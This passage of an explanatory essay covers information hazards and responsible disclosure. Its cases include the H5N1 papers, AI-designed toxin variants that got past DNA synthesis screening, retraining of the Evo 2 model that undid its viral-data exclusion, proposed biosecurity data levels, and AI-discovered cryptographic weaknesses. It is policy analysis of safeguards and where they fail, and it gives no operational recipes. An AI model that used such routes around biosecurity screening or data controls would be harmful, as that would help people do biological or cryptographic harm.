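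| Would withholding it do harm? | Yes, it could damage the international cooperation that flu preparedness depends on | Cooperation matters, but not enough to justify publishing this paper |

The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

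No attack based on the papers has become public since then. That fits the majority's view, but it does not refute the minority, who said that Fouchier's paper would make misuse possible, not that anyone would attempt it. The risk remains, because the papers are still available and biological tools are getting cheaper and better.

The benefits are almost as hard to judge. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) described the arguments for and against publication as largely unresolved six years later. Knowing which changes to look for in a virus helps less when samples arrive late, and the minority's complaint about slow monitoring is still current. Pandora Report's *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Legacy, US Dual-Use Oversight & WHO Biorisk Education* (2026) describes an expert's recommendations that laboratories sequence unusual bird flu cases faster and that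 regions share data in real time.

The delay seems to have been worthwhile. It lasted a few months and let the board question the researchers about what their results meant, which helped move the board from a unanimous vote against full publication to a majority in favor.

Both sides wanted a permanent system for controlled access. The board expected that findings requiring one would emerge "in the very near future", but no leading journal used such a system for another 13 years.

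### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) named the problem the board faced. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Its types include data hazards, which come from specific details such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and idea hazards, which come from a general idea even without the details. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to information that people can already access increases the risk.

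The board's first plan dealt only with the data hazard. It accepted the idea hazard because it wanted the world to know that H5N1 might become transmissible between people. The argument over the papers then created an attention hazard by publicising which two experiments worried the US government most. Lewis and colleagues give older examples of attention causing harm. When other countries renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and began developing its own. Al-Qaeda began a biological weapons programme partly because American officials had said how much they feared one.

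Secrecy can also prolong a false alarm. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not appear to neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence. That made it harder for other laboratories to develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories obtained the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

A case from 2001 is harder to judge. Australian researchers trying to control mice reported that a modified mouse virus had killed vaccinated animals. Critics feared that someone might do the same to smallpox, a related virus. Supporters thought other scientists needed the warning to avoid creating something similar by accident. The paper also prompted work on drugs that could help if a smallpox vaccine failed. Lewis and colleagues would demand stronger reasons for publishing this result than the toxin sequence, because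 the worst outcome was a threat to civilisation rather than a new weapon for terrorists.

They also argue that the danger depends on who might misuse a finding. Publishing an easily discovered fact gives little to a few sophisticated states if only they could use it, because they could probably discover it themselves. But if many less skilled people might use it, having to make even an easy discovery can stop most of them.

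### Harmless results that become dangerous together

Many harmful projects need several pieces of information, and Lewis and colleagues compare these to pieces of a puzzle. A published piece is less dangerous when many others are still missing, and the most dangerous piece to publish is the one that is hardest to discover. A simple model makes this precise. Let P be a group's chance of completing a project without a certain paper, and p its chance of solving the step in that paper by itself. If the steps are independent, publishing the paper raises the group's chance of success by

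P × (1/p − 1)

Suppose a group has a 20% chance of solving each of a project's five steps. Its chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. A paper that explains one step raises this to 0.16%, an increase of about an eighth of a percentage point, and reviewers could reasonably approve it. If other researchers later publish three of the remaining steps, the group's chance is 20% with the first paper and 4% without it. The first paper then adds 16 percentage points, 125 times as much as when it was published.

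None of the reviewers made a mistake on the evidence they had, since each assessed what one paper added to existing knowledge. Lewis and colleagues recommend that reviewers also forecast how the hazard will change, for example when a technique is about to become much cheaper. But a reviewer can't be expected to foresee every later paper that might combine with the one under review to create a hazard.

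An AI system that reads the whole literature changes the judgement even if nobody publishes anything new. Some of the steps may already be in print, in an obscure journal, in another language or in a paper about something else. A group that can't find such a paper gains nothing from it, but a system that finds it for them raises their chance of success as much as a new publication would. The system may also suggest solutions to unpublished steps.

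Ten thousand papers form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, too many for people to check themselves. This made dangerous combinations hard to find, much as the cost of an investigator's time made people in anonymised datasets hard to identify. Cheap AI labour weakens both protections, but it also helps defenders, who can search the same papers for treatments and for weaknesses that need attention.

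Much of the practical skill of laboratory work never appears in papers, and Lewis and colleagues say this unwritten knowledge may be an important barrier to misuse. In the five-step model, if one step depends on such skill and the group has a 20% chance of managing it, its overall chance is still only 20% even after an AI system has found all the other steps. Lewis and colleagues warn that this barrier may weaken as biology becomes easier to practise.

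Institutions can do little about old papers directly. A journal cannot recall its back issues, and a public list of the most dangerous papers would draw malicious groups' attention to them. Institutions can still control the physical materials and unpublished data that such groups may also need.

### Tiered access to a flaw in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for something dangerous. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety with the biochemist David Baker, tested whether AI tools for designing proteins could get around these checks. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that they sent altered versions of a known toxin to four companies, and virtually all of the versions passed the checks. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council advised Horvitz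 and Wittmann not to distribute the finding.

The researchers treated it like a newly found software flaw, which security experts keep secret until a fix is ready. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they spent ten months working confidentially with screening companies and biosecurity organisations to test and improve the software. The improved versions caught almost all of the altered sequences. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unknown how many would have been harmful. A preprint made the project public in December 2024, according to Microsoft, and Wittmann and colleagues published their paper in *Science* in October 2025.

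*Science* had rejected an earlier version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the vagueness was meant to make the work hard for malicious people to reproduce. The researchers resolved this by publishing the main findings and putting the sensitive material under tiered access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, manages the data and code, which the researchers sorted into tiers ranging from low-risk summaries to technical data and the most sensitive software.

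A researcher who wants restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and approved users sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Material can be declassified when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the programme permanently.

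This arrangement settles most of the questions that the WHO group could not answer in 2012, such as who decides and who is responsible for keeping the material secure. But the problem was easier, because the arrangement covers one study whose main users are specialists in screening and protein design, while the flu details had to reach public health laboratories in many countries during a possible emergency. The researchers also had time to repair the screening software before they published, and there is no equivalent repair for a flu virus.

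Approved users receive data under contract, so IBBIS has to rely on them to protect their copies, as UK Biobank did before 2024. A capable group might also repeat the work with its own design tools, just as a virologist could have filled in the details missing from the redacted flu papers. Microsoft's description gives no date or test for declassification, so material may stay restricted long after better screening has made it harmless.

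### Leaving viral data out of training

Some developers of biological AI models have tried to control the risk by leaving some data out of training. Evo 2, an open-weight model published in 2025, learned from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3, a model of proteins, left out viral proteins.

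*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both exclusions made the models do worse on tests involving viruses. Evo 2 performed poorly on predictions about viruses that infect people. But some of the same researchers then trained the published model further on such viruses. It became better at predicting the sequences of other human viruses held out of this training, and also improved on a test of predicting changes in a known virus.

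The exclusion therefore worked only until someone with the weights trained the model on the missing data, which is consistent with the evidence on retraining in *Deep Ignorance*. The retrained model improved on the published Evo 2, but this does not show that it was as good as a model trained on viruses from the start, or that it could design a dangerous virus.

Excluding data from training also has drawbacks. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) says that the main way to do so is to remove large swaths of data, while the most competitive AI systems learn from as much data as possible. A model that knows little about viruses is also less useful to people developing vaccines. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University said that developers had to guess what to leave out because they had no expert-backed guidance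 on which data were risky.

### Biosecurity data levels

In February 2026 Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues proposed in *Science* that governments control the most dangerous data before it reaches AI developers. In a companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into five biosecurity data levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main restriction |
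|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on downloads |
| 2 | How certain animal viruses spread between species or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people more harmful or harder to treat | Approval of each use, inside a secure environment |
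| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses could become worse than known natural ones | Screening of users in advance, inside a secure environment |

The secure environments at the two highest levels would have an airlock for checking results before they leave. Researchers could not export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights might carry the dangerous ability and checks on ordinary results might miss it. This rule would require secure environments with enough computing power to train large models, and existing ones mostly serve other kinds of health research.

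Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the rules only to newly created data. New restrictions on data that is already public would burden law-abiding researchers without stopping others. A laboratory can still decide where to put a dataset it is about to produce. Producing detailed data on how viruses behave also takes money and expertise, so there are fewer places to supervise than there are people who can train a model. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, also wants to focus on the very large datasets that scientists will generate in the coming years to train stronger models.

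How much a rule for new data achieves depends on whether dangerous models need that data. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs measurements of what viruses do, because genetic sequences alone contain too little information about how a virus behaves in a body. They concede that several models already predict some properties of viruses from sequences, and that their scheme would need revision if models could generalise well from such data. The rule would help against models that need measurements nobody has made yet, but it would not prevent the kind of further training that weakened Evo 2's exclusion, because large collections of viral sequences are already public.

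The scheme could also make publishing models safer. If the data needed to retrain a model for harm is hard to obtain, its developer has less reason to withhold the weights. Restricting a small class of data could then replace many restrictions on models, and most biologists would probably prefer that.

A new, independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for the United States. Scientists would classify their planned data before collecting it, and committees would review the classification within a guaranteed time. Bloomfield and colleagues want the rules to cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants, and to be clear enough that similar cases get similar answers. They don't want the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to have the final say, because it also funds much of the research.

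At a 2025 meeting held 50 years after the Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. They endorsed the general idea rather than these particular levels, which Bloomfield and colleagues call preliminary and want others to test.

### Objections and replies

Experience with access controls supports the case for open science. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some refusals seemed arbitrary or aimed at research the committees disliked. Appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues cite these complaints and propose deadlines, appeals to a neutral body and a narrow scope in response. The deadlines and appeals will work only if governments pay for enough reviewers, and the scope could still expand over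 time.

The botulinum toxin case also suggests that when researchers restrict data because of an alarming claim, other laboratories should get early access to check the claim. A committee that looks only for possible misuse could easily turn away the people most likely to find out that the danger is not real.

Managed access may also make some data easier to use. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues for a managed-access framework partly because American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems. Bloomfield and colleagues also expect their scheme to encourage common standards. Data that researchers cannot find or combine is not very open in practice, so a well-run secure platform could improve access for some of them. It would not help those who can already download what they need in a minute.

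Scientists who follow the rules also have to pay for security that brings them no publications. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which proposes similar tiers for models and software, recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a secure platform, which usage fees would then help support.

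Those fees raise a question of fairness between countries. Outbreaks often begin in countries with few well-funded laboratories, and health agencies elsewhere rely on those countries to share samples. Under a WHO agreement adopted in 2011, countries share flu viruses with pandemic potential, and those who receive them share the resulting benefits. WHO said in December 2011 that the H5N1 experiments must not undermine this agreement. A country may well decide not to send its next virus abroad if it has to apply to an American board to see what researchers learned from the last one.

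NTI's *AIxBio* answers in general terms that security should be balanced with equitable access. Bloomfield and colleagues say that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. This would prevent work from moving to the country with the weakest rules, but it would not by itself give poorer countries access. Guaranteeing the country that supplied a virus the right to use the resulting data free of charge would address the complaint more directly. But more people in more places would then have the data, which would raise the chance of a leak.

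The hardest objection is that data access controls could slow the response to a new pandemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines what would have happened if the proposed levels had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and the vaccine makers Moderna and BioNTech were using early data well before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research on how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies would probably have fallen into level 3 or 4.

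Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But according to the post, somebody would have had to decide that the outbreak was significant before anyone knew how far it would spread, perhaps through a committee that had never met. The post calls for a fast exception that does not depend on deliberation. The data could be opened automatically once health authorities confirm that a new virus has infected a certain number of people. This would avoid the delay, but some of those outbreaks would fade out and the data would stay public.

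Secure access during normal times could make a delay less harmful, because vetted vaccine researchers would already be working with restricted data on related viruses. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans managed access to its own pandemic preparedness platform, so at least one organisation whose purpose is a fast response considers managed access compatible with speed.

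The exception also needs to define a significant and ongoing outbreak. H5N1 has been spreading widely among birds for years and has infected other mammals and some people. If that counts, the exception would leave new data unrestricted for the virus that caused the 2011 dispute. Otherwise, the restrictions would apply to the people watching for the pandemic that both halves of the US board feared.

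## Code-breaking results and recorded encrypted messages

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message can store it until they find a way to read it. The sender cannot recall the stored copy, just as a publisher cannot recall a released dataset. Much internet traffic relies on public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that the security of public-key encryption depends on unproven assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. If one of these assumptions turns out to be false, old recordings may become readable.

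The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Security experts call this threat "harvest now, decrypt later".

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to three lengths of time. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years an organisation needs to replace its cipher, and z the years until someone can break the old one. Some messages will be exposed if

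x + y > z

Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the cipher takes 5 years, and someone breaks the old cipher after 12 years. The organisation sends its last message under the old cipher in year 5. That message must stay secret until year 15, so it is exposed for 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 years. Messages from the first two years are safe because they no longer need to be secret when the cipher is broken.

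If the organisation replaced its cipher in two years instead of five, none of its messages would be exposed. But if the break came after eight years, a message sent today would be exposed for two years even if the organisation changed ciphers tomorrow, because a new cipher protects only new messages.

The replacements are called post-quantum ciphers because they are designed to resist quantum computers, which could break today's public-key encryption if anyone built a large enough one. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish the change, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. An agency that takes until 2035 and handles information that must stay secret for ten years needs its old ciphers to last about 19 years. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*,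 reported the NSA's warning that some of what organisations buy today may be impossible to secure later.

For anonymised data, x is how long people need to stay unidentified, and z is the time until someone can identify them. A medical record may need protection for a lifetime, and a genome for longer, to protect the person's children. The publisher of such data can't predict z any better than the user of a cipher can predict when it will be broken.

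The main difference is in y. A company that changes ciphers can protect next year's messages even if someone breaks the old cipher, but a hospital that adopts a safer way of releasing data can't give its patients new medical histories, and an attacker may use the new release as auxiliary data against the old one. Anonymised data also has no single date of failure, since people become identifiable one by one. Anyone can also download a public dataset, whereas only someone who recorded the encrypted traffic can benefit from a broken cipher.

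### How the estimates moved in 2026

HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

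The attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, exposed no recorded messages, because a signature shows who sent a message but does not hide its contents. Nobody had deployed HAWK either, so publishing the attack did little harm, and it kept a weak design from becoming a standard. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", since the world was still choosing its new ciphers.

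The PostQuantum.com article also covers two records for factoring, the problem that the older public-key system RSA depends on. Before these, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long, a record set in 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number, and on 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit one. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing software to run on graphics chips.

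The agents had made an old method faster, and that alone does not bring ordinary RSA keys within reach. By the standard estimate for the best published method, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one, which Weis thinks many organisations with large data centres could now manage. But a 2,048-bit number, a common size for RSA keys, takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. Still, the new records show that six years without one are poor evidence that the next six will be the same.

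The replacement ciphers may not stay secure either. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical basis of several new US standards. Two weeks earlier it had shown the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises researchers on disclosing advances, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that breaking even the weakest versions of the standards this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, but it expected others to improve the attack.

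CIRG still recommends moving to the new ciphers, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far less work. It also encourages hybrids, which combine ciphers based on different mathematics. An attacker who has recorded a hybrid message must break both ciphers to read it, so z becomes the later of two dates. If each cipher has an independent 10% chance of being broken while the message still matters, the chance that both are broken in that time is 1%.

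### A warning without the details

Anthropic and OpenAI handled a more serious discovery differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

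The companies also moved up the replacement of ciphers in their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Changing ciphers early is expensive, so this is the strongest evidence in the statement of how seriously they take the findings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

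Three days before the statement, the NSA had published guidance telling operators of sensitive systems to remove several widely used methods, but it did not say that anyone had weakened them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and urged people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected these reactions, along with British officials' assurance that there was "no immediate threat". Outsiders could not tell how urgent the problem was, but they had good reason to start replacing their ciphers.

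Mosca's inequality helps explain why a warning without details can be a sensible compromise. Disclosure leads people to change ciphers sooner, which lowers y, but it may also help attackers, which lowers z. The table uses the earlier example with invented effects for each kind of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Years to replace the cipher (y) | Years until a break (z) | Exposure of the last message under the old cipher | Exposure of a message sent today |
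|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 12 | 3 years | None |
| Warning only | 3 | 11 | 2 years | None |
| Full publication | 2 | 8 | 4 years | 2 years |

For the last message sent under the old cipher, disclosure helps if it shortens the time needed to replace the cipher by more than it brings forward the break. For messages an eavesdropper has already recorded, only the time until the break (z) matters, so disclosure can't help and may hurt. Giving software defenders early access raises a milder version of this conflict, because repairing a program protects it from the old flaw, whereas replacing a cipher doesn't protect messages already recorded.

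### Proving a result without publishing it

On 31 March 2026, Google published a new estimate of what a quantum computer would need to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin, about ten times lower than previous estimates. Google had published such work in full before, but this time it withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations that the computer would carry out. Succinct's *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto* quotes its reason, the growing risk that adversaries would use "detailed cryptanalytic blueprints". Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that Google instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without learning the secret behind it. Google was trying to avoid asking people to spend a lot of money on its word alone.

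A standard illustration uses two balls that differ only in colour and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend shows you one ball, puts both behind their back, then shows you either the same ball or the other one. You say whether they switched. If you couldn't see a difference, you would be right half the time, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know either ball's colour.

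Google did not need this kind of exchange to show that a hidden circuit worked and stayed within a stated size. A program checked the circuit, and Google published a proof that the program had accepted it. The fingerprints that Anthropic published for unpatched software flaws are weaker because outsiders can use them to check a finding only after its details come out.

A zero-knowledge proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm exploited flaws in Google's software to produce a valid-looking proof of an even better result, without any advance in quantum computing. Google fixed the software, and the flaws did not affect Google's scientific claims. Google's proof also covered only the circuits. The company's conclusion that an early quantum computer could break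 a key in as little as nine minutes depends on further assumptions about machines that nobody has built.

Symbolic Software (2026) called the approach "in principle, a reasonable application" of such proofs. The approach could also suit some unpublished AI findings. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on Green's blog, points out that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A program could do the same check in secret. Smaller improvements are harder to verify, and even when a computer has checked the proof of one, experts need to confirm that the right theorem was proved.

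### How long withholding helps

Google's circuits stayed secret for about two months. By 2 June other researchers had reproduced and improved them, according to *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). They knew from Google's published estimate that a better circuit existed and roughly how good it was, so the search seemed worth the effort. Two months is very little compared with the years that organisations need to change ciphers. Reproducing the circuits so soon probably did no harm in this case, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run them.

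The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found may be easier to exploit, and two companies had already found such weaknesses separately. They have not said whether they found the same ones, but a third developer with a similar model may well do so too. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every month and the average wait is R months, the chance that nobody has rediscovered a result after M months is

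e^(−M/R)

| Average time to rediscovery | Chance that the secret lasts 7 months | Chance that it lasts 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | Practically zero |
| 2 years | 75% | 14% |
| 10 years | 94% | 67% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed about seven months for their own systems, and the first federal deadline is roughly four years away. Withholding results could therefore protect the companies that move fastest but not most other organisations. The real chance of rediscovery probably rises as models improve, and the warning may have prompted more people to look.

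In the two-period model, waiting became less valuable as a rival became more likely to publish. With code-breaking, a rival can cause the harm without publishing. An intelligence service that found the same weakness would have strong reason to keep it secret and decrypt the messages it had recorded, so defenders might never learn that the service had found it.

### Pausing the research

The NSA reportedly wanted more than secrecy about results. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). VandeHei confirms the request but says it is unclear whether all three complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause. The NSA was also considering security clearances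 for sensitive work, limits on what customers could do with commercial models, and its own first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements.

One argument for a pause is that nobody can steal results the laboratories have not produced. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the laboratories' work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research and "who sees what when".

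The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of the field, supports careful disclosure of results when defenders need time to respond, but opposes slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that people trust today's ciphers because researchers have spent decades publicly trying to break them, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on which products people buy. Anthropic and OpenAI cited it with approval in their statement, although both had reportedly paused their own research.

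Her argument is strongest if American laboratories have only a short lead. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If code-breaking ability follows general ability, a two-month pause would use up about two thirds of that lead. A pause would be safer if the lead were longer, or if there were strong evidence that thieves were close to getting the results.

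If the NSA saw a code-breaking result first, it could use the weakness to read foreign messages before telling anyone to fix it. Requiring security clearances could also exclude the people best able to check the work. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research if the government classified it.

CIRG asks AI laboratories to share what they tried, which ciphers resisted and how much effort they spent on each. The people choosing the next ciphers need this information, and a list of failed attacks helps an adversary much less than a working method would.
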